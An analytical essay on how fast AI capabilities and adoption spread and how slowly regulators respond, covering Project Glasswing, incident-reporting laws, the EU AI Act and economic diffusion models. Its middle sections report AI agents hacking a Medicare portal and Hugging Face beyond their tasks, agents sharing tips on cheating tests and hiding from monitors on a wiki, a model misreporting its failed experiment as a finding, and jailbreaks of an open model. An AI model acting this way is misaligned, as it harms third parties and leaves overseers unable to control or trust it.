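In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards.

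Toner argues that governments can track the most advanced models because training them takes enormous computing clusters. Stopping the spread of a given capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year as the cost of achieving it falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She concludes that governments cannot prevent a capability from spreading indefinitely, so they should use the time before it spreads to prepare.

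She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the wide release of new capabilities, as proposed waiting periods aim to do. The other is to forecast capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start preparing before any model has them. If the lag is four months, a reliable forecast six months ahead gives defenders ten months to prepare.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short for the necessary preparations, especially if several threats arrive together. New techniques could also suddenly make models that anyone can already download more dangerous, leaving almost no time to prepare.

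*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time. It divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation on the other three.

Some defences against AI misuse do not depend on controlling the model, so they still work after its weights are public. For example, criminals may use AI to write emails that trick employees into giving them access to company files. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise such emails, and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful.

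### Project Glasswing

A developer can create a buffer through staged release, making a model available to a few users first and to others later. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on its own. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 other organisations that received access at launch, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software received access too, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the programme later grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

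The participants used the model to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

Progress was slower on open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects and estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws. It had reported about 530 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them more time for fixes. If the 530 reports all came in the six and a half weeks after the launch, reporting all 3,900 at that pace would take about 11 months.

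In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic said that maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so it expected many more patches soon, and that publishing details earlier would help attackers. Outsiders still had little to check. Garrity (2026) noted that Anthropic published a ledger of its findings on 22 May and did not update it until the project was almost five months old.

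Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests support Anthropic's view that Mythos was a large advance, but they do not show that it was unique. AISI counts both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability since it began testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to developers on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

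The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company released a public version even though it had said less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient. That version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June with new safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to Glasswing participants.

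In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight equivalent, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch's figures are consistent with their findings. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model matched the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier, around when Mythos was announced.

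Glasswing participants therefore had roughly four to five months before anyone could download a comparable model. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in its browser, but probably too short for many volunteer maintainers. Patches also protect only people who have installed them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to work out attacks before the updates reached users.

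### Access to a model and its use in industry

An obvious objection is that industry doesn't necessarily depend on a model just because anyone can download it. Many Chinese hospitals, for example, announced that they were adopting DeepSeek long before their staff used it much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

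The objection holds for industries but not for attackers, who need only one copy of the model and no one's approval. Defenders against misuse may have only the months measured here, while an industry's regulator also has the years that firms take to adopt the technology and reorganise around it.

Open-weight models could still shorten those years. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. A difference that large would make adoption worthwhile for many firms. Cloutier and colleagues also think newer open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding work that companies pay Anthropic for.

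Open weights also change what a regulator can do after firms have adopted a model. If 50 insurers use the same closed model and it undervalues a certain kind of claim, its developer can correct the fault for all of them at once. If each insurer runs its own downloaded copy, the regulator has to find all 50 and get each to replace it. But a developer cannot alter a downloaded copy, so an evaluator who tests an insurer's copy can be more confident that the insurer will still be using the same version a year later.

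## How long evaluators, regulators and legislators have taken

The hypothetical authorities in earlier sections needed six months to notice a fault, nine months to evaluate it, a year to agree on a rule and another year to bring it into force. Some real authorities have acted much faster, and others much slower. Italy restricted DeepSeek's chatbot ten days after the company released R1, while the European Union's duties for high-risk uses of AI will begin more than six years after the European Commission proposed them.

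These comparisons depend on what counts as a response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a test for responses to AI-controlled robots that also works for other kinds of AI. A response counts only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or gives affected people funding or other practical support. Public statements and early consultations do not count.

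Liu suggests measuring how long deployments and their effects take to become reliably visible, and then how long institutions take to act once someone has verified the signal. Evaluation falls between these two periods, because someone has to verify the signal before institutions act. Liu also measures how long help takes to reach affected workers. Other useful indicators are how often firms report, how late their reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover, because an authority may respond within days to everything it knows about and still know about few deployments.

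### Noticing: the Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

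| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
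| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

Nearly all of the delay came before the government knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and then took another 29 days to report it. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for a day and a half. Staff then took four days to confirm the flaw.

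Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), was already watching for incidents of this kind. On 24 July it published a notice about OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The Medicare breach had happened five weeks earlier, and nobody had yet told the government about it.

The harm was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had seen only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The government depended on OpenAI to find and report the breach, because an agent that quietly copies files gives its victims little to notice. People might have noticed a more destructive intrusion sooner.

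### What the reporting deadlines cover

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for ordinary reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

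If both deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 27 August under California's deadline and by 15 August under New York's. The total delay would have fallen from 83 days to 69 or 57. Neither deadline could have shortened the first 54 days, because both run from the time the developer learns of an incident.

Neither law would probably have required a report, even if the breach had happened in the United States after both took effect. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer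 in a way that materially increases such a risk. New York's definition is almost the same. The published facts about the Medicare breach fit none of these categories.

Other recent incidents seem to fall outside the laws. For about two months, OpenAI agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover this incident or the attack on Hugging Face.

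The wiki's moderators had noticed the agents' pages by June, when they began deleting them. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the deadline.

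By Liu's indicators, the state laws do well on reporting speed and badly on coverage. The states also need staff to read the reports. New York's new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), a little over three months before developers must start reporting to it. The office must publish its first summary of incidents in January 2028, with the details anonymised. Legislators who wait for that summary will have no statewide picture of AI incidents until a year after the law takes effect.

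### Evaluating: weeks before release, months in the workplace

Outside evaluators usually have a few weeks with a new model before its release. The research group METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its April 2025 release and about four with GPT-5 before its August 2025 release. In its o3 report, METR warned that the model could have been more capable than its tests showed, because the testing was relatively short and used simple supporting software. The British and American government institutes that jointly tested OpenAI's o1 similarly wrote in December 2024 that more time could have broadened their findings.

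Evaluators can run existing tests in a few weeks, but they need longer when a new model makes those tests unreliable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first received a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before its release on 5 February. The model often remarked that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model on schedule, without evidence from those experiments.

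Evaluators also have little time after an incident. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan reports that they had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week around the breach, which left out a separate compromise of its own systems that continued afterwards. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on OpenAI for access and have to avoid losing it. More time would not have solved that problem, because OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine.

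Tests in real workplaces take months because researchers have to wait for people to do their jobs. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Testing the model alone would not have shown this, because the result depended on how people worked with it.

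The trial was quick for workplace research, but by the time METR published the results in July, they already described an older generation of models. Most of the developers had used Claude 3.5 or 3.7, and Anthropic had released Claude 4 in May. Studies of DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals similarly lagged behind its deployment.

The nine months that the hypothetical authorities spend on evaluation are therefore too long for a laboratory test but about right for a workplace trial. Which one they need depends on the fault they are looking for. A laboratory can check in days whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but someone has to watch an insurer's clerks at work to find out whether they catch the claims model's mistakes.

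### The EU AI Act: seven years from proposal to full application

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The law's duties vary with the level of risk and take effect at different times. The last two dates in the table come from Liu and reflect an amendment passed in 2026.

| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
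| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on its main terms | 2.6 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses apply | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 7.3 |

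Legislators took a little over two and a half years to agree on the law, even though they had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through. Putting it into effect will take longer, as the first group of high-risk duties will begin four years after the agreement.

The nature of the duties explains much of this. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, make them accurate enough and allow for effective human oversight. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs to know how accurate it must be, and European standards bodies were supposed to supply such details but fell behind schedule. Member states also had to appoint authorities to enforce the law. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively.

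In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists in mid-2024, just as the law was becoming final. They agreed that whether AI rules stay useful as the technology changes would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' technical details or scope. Hardly any of them worked in industry, and companies that had to comply might have put more weight on the wording.

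### The ban on "nudification" apps

The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The ban was one of the fastest in EU technology law. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026.

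The European Parliament and the member states added a ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to a bill that was already under way, the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules and postpone some of them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month, and the Commission announced that the ban had started to apply on 2 December. That was about eleven months after the Grok images, and companies had the last four of those months to comply.

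Legislators could move quickly partly because they had a deadline. If they had not passed the amendment by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties they wanted to postpone would have taken effect. The ban was also much simpler than those duties. A company does not need a technical standard to stop selling an app that digitally undresses people, and few groups were willing to defend such apps in public. By contrast, banks, hospitals and employers all have legitimate uses for high-risk AI and reasons to argue about the details of the rules.

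The ban looks slower when measured from the first such apps. DeepNude, which made fake nude images of women, attracted worldwide attention in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, but imitators followed. The ban came seven and a half years after DeepNude drew that attention, which is longer than the AI Act will have taken to get from its proposal to its first high-risk duties. In 2026, legislators took only months to respond once an incident had made a known problem politically urgent.

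### State laws in California and New York

American states have passed narrower laws in less time. In AGORA's archive of AI laws, the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* dates the bill's proposal to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September, 265 days later. The law took effect in January 2026, just under a year after it was proposed. But California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. Measured from when that earlier bill was introduced, the process took almost two years.

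New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on condition of further changes. The final version, which brought many of the act's definitions into line with California's, became law in March 2026. It will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed the act.

Both laws could move faster than the AI Act because they require less. They mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. California's legislature noted in its law that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. Requiring companies to continue an existing practice takes less preparation than regulating how thousands of employers, banks and hospitals use AI.

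### US federal documents and the sectors they leave out

U.S. federal legislators have written about AI far more often than they have regulated it. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including laws, executive orders, agency guidance and bills that never passed. A language model rated how fully each document covered 14 sectors and 24 risks. Hung and colleagues then compared these ratings with a survey of 272 experts on how vulnerable each sector was.

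| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 68% |
| Other public administration | 392 (57%) | 69% |
| Information | 310 (45%) | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 39% |

Finance and health care had the largest gaps between vulnerability and coverage. The typical expert rated finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, but only 20% of the documents that discuss AI-enabled fraud and scams mention the sector. The standard for "detailed" coverage is low, since several sentences on specific measures usually meet it.

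These figures measure how much attention a sector gets, which is a weak guide to how well it is protected. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order, and a single binding rule for banks could provide more protection than 90 documents that mention them. Finance is also one of the sectors adopting AI fastest, so federal bodies have had less time to fill gaps in oversight there than in slower sectors such as restaurants.

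Hung and colleagues give only a few examples of delay. Three measures in their collection took 664, 445 and 435 days to go from proposal to enactment. The slowest created research fellowships in hydrology and named AI as a possible research priority. The second set up AI training for government purchasing staff, and the third dealt with human trafficking. None of them seems to regulate how private companies use AI, and measures that did would probably attract more opposition. All three passed, so they cannot show how long a proposal takes when it has to be reintroduced in one Congress after another.

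Even these delays are long compared with how quickly AI is developing and spreading. Hung and colleagues point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. Adoption among American firms has been growing at a logistic rate (r) of about 0.5 per year. At that rate, it would rise from 25% to about 45% in 664 days, while legislators were still considering a single measure.

### Laws that already apply

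People often reply that most AI needs no new law because existing law applies from the first day. An insurer that underpays its customers breaks its contracts whether a clerk or a model calculated the payment. Consumer protection law covers misleading claims by a chatbot, and medical malpractice law covers a doctor who follows bad advice from one. Hung and colleagues partly accept this argument. Their collection leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, and they note that finance and health care are already heavily regulated. But they add that general rules may not fully deal with problems such as opaque decisions and manipulation by algorithms.

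For decades, American states have regulated how insurers handle claims, so insurance regulators did not have to wait for legislatures to act on AI. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, told insurers in a model bulletin that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the rules against unfair claims practices.

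If existing law covered the fault in the earlier example, where an insurer's model undervalues a certain kind of claim, the hypothetical authorities could skip the two years of making a rule. They would still spend 15 months noticing and evaluating the fault. If they started when 10% of insurers had adopted such systems and r was 0.5, they could act at about 17% adoption instead of 36%.

The saving depends on someone noticing the fault. A customer who receives $9,200 for damage worth $10,000 may not know that a model made the estimate, or that thousands of others were underpaid in the same way. Each complaint looks like an ordinary dispute about one claim. A regulator could find the pattern by comparing many claims, but it would need a reason to look. Six months may be too little time to notice a fault like this.

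Enforcement can also be slow. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over its use of a model that predicts how long older patients need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company had relied on the model to cut off care that patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denied using the model to decide what it would pay for. In February 2025, 15 months after the families sued, a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. The court had not yet considered whether the model's predictions were wrong.

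Existing law can also be unclear when an AI agent acts without instructions. In most countries, a person who hacked into a government portal would be committing a crime. An OpenAI agent did this in Australia after being asked only to research medical spending. The government set up a taskforce to investigate whether anyone had broken the law and whether current laws were adequate. It also plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Under Liu's definition, a formal investigation by the taskforce would count as a response, but the plan to legislate would not.

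## Would more capable AI spread in a sudden jump?

Factory owners had to rearrange their machines to get the full benefit of electric motors, and insurers had to connect their websites to their internal records before customers could file claims online. Much of the delay in earlier cases came from this work of fitting a technology into a firm, which people had to do. If an AI could do it, those cases might be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

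The argument for a sudden jump has four premises:

1. Fitting today's AI models into a firm's work is costly, so many firms wait or use them only lightly.
2. A capable enough AI worker would do most of the fitting itself.
3. Its arrival would make deep use worthwhile for firms in many industries at about the same time.
4. There would be enough computing power to serve them all.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to build a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a firm, use its software and complete long projects alone. He thought weaker models took so much tedious work to integrate that many firms might not finish before the drop-in worker arrived. Those firms would then go straight from light to extensive use of AI, and its economic value could jump.

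The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that are not yet good enough (Patel, 2025). He argues that firms hire people all the time, and that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes. Employers also take a risk on every new hire, whereas they could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well.

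### What the models can do

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. According to Scale AI, which helped create the index, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

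The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% that November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the rise came from better supporting software. In the mid-2026 tests, for example, a second AI agent criticised each draft and the first revised it.

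METR measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates how long a task can take them before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its length was only about 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an employer would want.

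The length of the software tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to how well it does other work. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take people over ten hours, though with wide uncertainty. The same model scored 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index, where the typical project takes people about that long. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Models still could not do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some tasks that take a professional much longer.

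Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those results if a person had submitted them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers newer models, tested in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

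Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models pass the standard for each. This kind of adoption grows one task at a time, even if a new model can complete several at once.

### Could an AI fit itself into a firm?

An AI that operates ordinary software makes some integration work unnecessary. Huashan Hospital in Shanghai has 186 core systems. Connecting a model to all of them would be a large project, but an agent could in principle open each one on a screen, as a doctor does. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test programs. The model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The hospital would still have to decide which records the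 agent could see and who would be responsible for its mistakes.

Patel thinks that models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI company could train a model to do this for one laboratory, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and training a model for every such task would cost more than it saved. A human assistant learns the local method from a few corrections. Similarly, a claims handler at an insurer might learn which garages inflate their bills.

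An AI that installs itself must also notice when it has done the job badly. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. An insurer's agent that made the same kind of mistake could set up a faulty claims process and report that it works.

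Patel thinks AI companies will fix this weakness gradually as they develop on-the-job learning, that human-level learning may take another five to ten years, and that rivals will copy each advance. The cost of fitting AI into firms would then fall in steps. He may underestimate how useful models can be without such learning. He expected them to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the leading developers' revenues will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold annually. That growth rate implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026.

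### Would many firms reach their thresholds together?

A firm that doesn't know which projects an AI will get right has to check them all and pay a person to redo the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an AI attempt costs $50 and checking it costs $40. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost is

50 + 40 + (1 − p) × 200

With p at 15.8%, trying the AI first has an expected cost of $258, so the firm should hire the freelancer for $200. At 41.3%, the expected cost is $207, still slightly more than the freelancer. The AI becomes cheaper when p passes (50 + 40)/200, or 45%. A small improvement in a model can therefore change the decision of every firm in this position.

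The break-even success rate differs between firms, though. If checking costs $10 where a program can test the result and $110 where an expert has to inspect it, the break-even rate ranges from 30% to 80%. Many firms can still become willing to adopt within a short period, without any single breakthrough, if models improve quickly relative to these differences. The log-odds of the score on the Remote Labor Index, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose by about 3.2 a year between October 2025 and November 2026. A success rate that continued at that pace would go from 30% to 80% in about eight months.

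Price works against a sudden jump. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If an attempt cost the full $150, the firm with $40 checking costs would need a success rate of 95%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks, and expects AI's impact to become more uneven across the economy. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Fable 5.2 no better than a cheaper Claude model for most everyday purposes, though he considered its Remote Labor Index result a large and important gain.

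High prices may only delay adoption. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026. A task that isn't valuable enough to justify paying for the best model in 2026 may justify paying for an equally good model a year or two later. Tasks of different value would then become worth using AI for at different times.

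### Is there enough computing power?

Li and Bye estimated how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run. They started from forecasts of shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component whose supply limits AI chip production. They converted these forecasts into a number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With today's best models, agents running day and night could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure was about 8 billion.

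These figures assume that every chip runs agents. If only 20% of the computing power served paying customers, as Li and Bye assume for revenue, the best models could supply as many hours of work as 28 to 140 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The hardware could therefore support a very large rise in American use by the end of 2027, but probably not the same rise everywhere with the best models. An hour of an agent's work isn't worth the same as an hour of a person's, because agents work faster and the quality of their work varies.

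A jump before then would run into shortages. A tenfold increase in demand for agents would take about 18 months to meet if the capacity to run them kept growing at the rate Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. In the meantime, prices would rise or suppliers would ration access, and firms with less valuable uses would have to wait. Li and Bye also see a possibility that demand will grow too slowly, leaving a glut of agents.

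### Separate speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual spread in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, the adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of firms and institutions around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in one does not remove the limits on the others.

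A new model can improve within months because researchers can test it on a computer. Product developers then have to make it reliable, which may require real-world experience. Self-driving cars could handle many roads years before companies could run them without a driver, because the cars had to handle rare situations too. Once a product works, users have to learn what to trust it with. Reorganising work around it takes longest because that involves contracts, professional roles, laws and habits.

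Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical work to change most slowly. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American supplier of medical records software, sold the tool after it performed well in the company's own tests, but in one hospital study it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help when the doctor has not yet noticed the infection. A hospital could discover such a flaw only by trying the tool on its own patients.

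Recent data fit the idea that AI capability and adoption grow at separate speeds. The log-odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 3.2 a year, while in Census Bureau data the log-odds of a firm using AI rose by about 0.5 a year. Patel can reply that firms were right to wait, since even the best model still failed most of the index's projects. If models pass 80 or 90% on such tests in the next few years and deep use still grows slowly, missing capability will no longer be a good explanation for slow adoption.

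The claim about reorganisation is the most debatable. A capable AI could do some of the work that slows firms down, such as moving records between systems, rewriting old software and documenting how a department operates. Other delays do not depend on intelligence. A hospital has to wait a year to find out whether patients survive that long, and an employer may have agreed to consult a union before changing anyone's job. A better AI can shorten delays caused by unfinished work much more than these other delays, so a jump is more likely in software or marketing than in medicine.

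### Bottlenecks

A job usually consists of several tasks, and the tasks AI cannot do limit the gain from automating the rest. Suppose an insurance claim takes an adjuster ten hours, and AI can do nine hours of that work almost instantly. If the remaining hour is a visit to a damaged house, the adjuster can handle at most ten times as many claims as before, even if automating the other nine hours becomes cheaper.

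Quality can also be a bottleneck. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modelled production as a series of tasks in which one failure can ruin the whole product. If processing a claim takes ten steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets only 60% of claims entirely right. That share rises to 90% at 99% accuracy per step, and to 99% at 99.9%. A few percentage points of improvement at each step can therefore turn a tool that needs constant checking into one that rarely needs it, which makes a late, rapid rise in use more likely.

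The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), point out that growth may depend less on what we do well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. Epoch AI notes that general-purpose robots have lagged behind other AI, so much knowledge work may be automated before physical work. In a simple model, let R be the amount of remote work, P the amount of physical work and Y total output, with all three starting at 1:

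Y = 1/((1/3)/R + (2/3)/P)

If remote work accounts for a third of the economy and is a poor substitute for physical work, then using AI to do ten times as much remote work, with physical work unchanged, would raise output by 43%. Even unlimited remote work would raise output by only 50%. The gain would be larger if the two kinds of work substituted for each other more easily.

But a bottleneck limits output more than it limits adoption. An insurer that automates 90% of its claims work has adopted AI deeply and may have let most of its clerks go, even if national output barely changes. Dependence on AI could therefore rise quickly without much effect on the wider economy. UCLA Anderson Review reports that companies with many remote workers have been adopting AI fastest, so dependence may grow first in the work that a drop-in remote worker would do.

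Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that the remaining human tasks will hold AI back for long. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), he bets that AI's economically useful abilities are growing faster than people's advantages over it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, but by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Clark's bet therefore seems more likely to hold for a software company than for a hospital, where someone still has to examine the patient.

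### Firms with nothing to reorganise

An industry can change even if its existing firms don't. A new firm can design its work around AI from the start, just as most new cotton mills in North Carolina opened with electricity while older mills kept their steam engines. If the new firm charges much less, it can take customers from firms that are still deciding what to do, and some of those firms will close.

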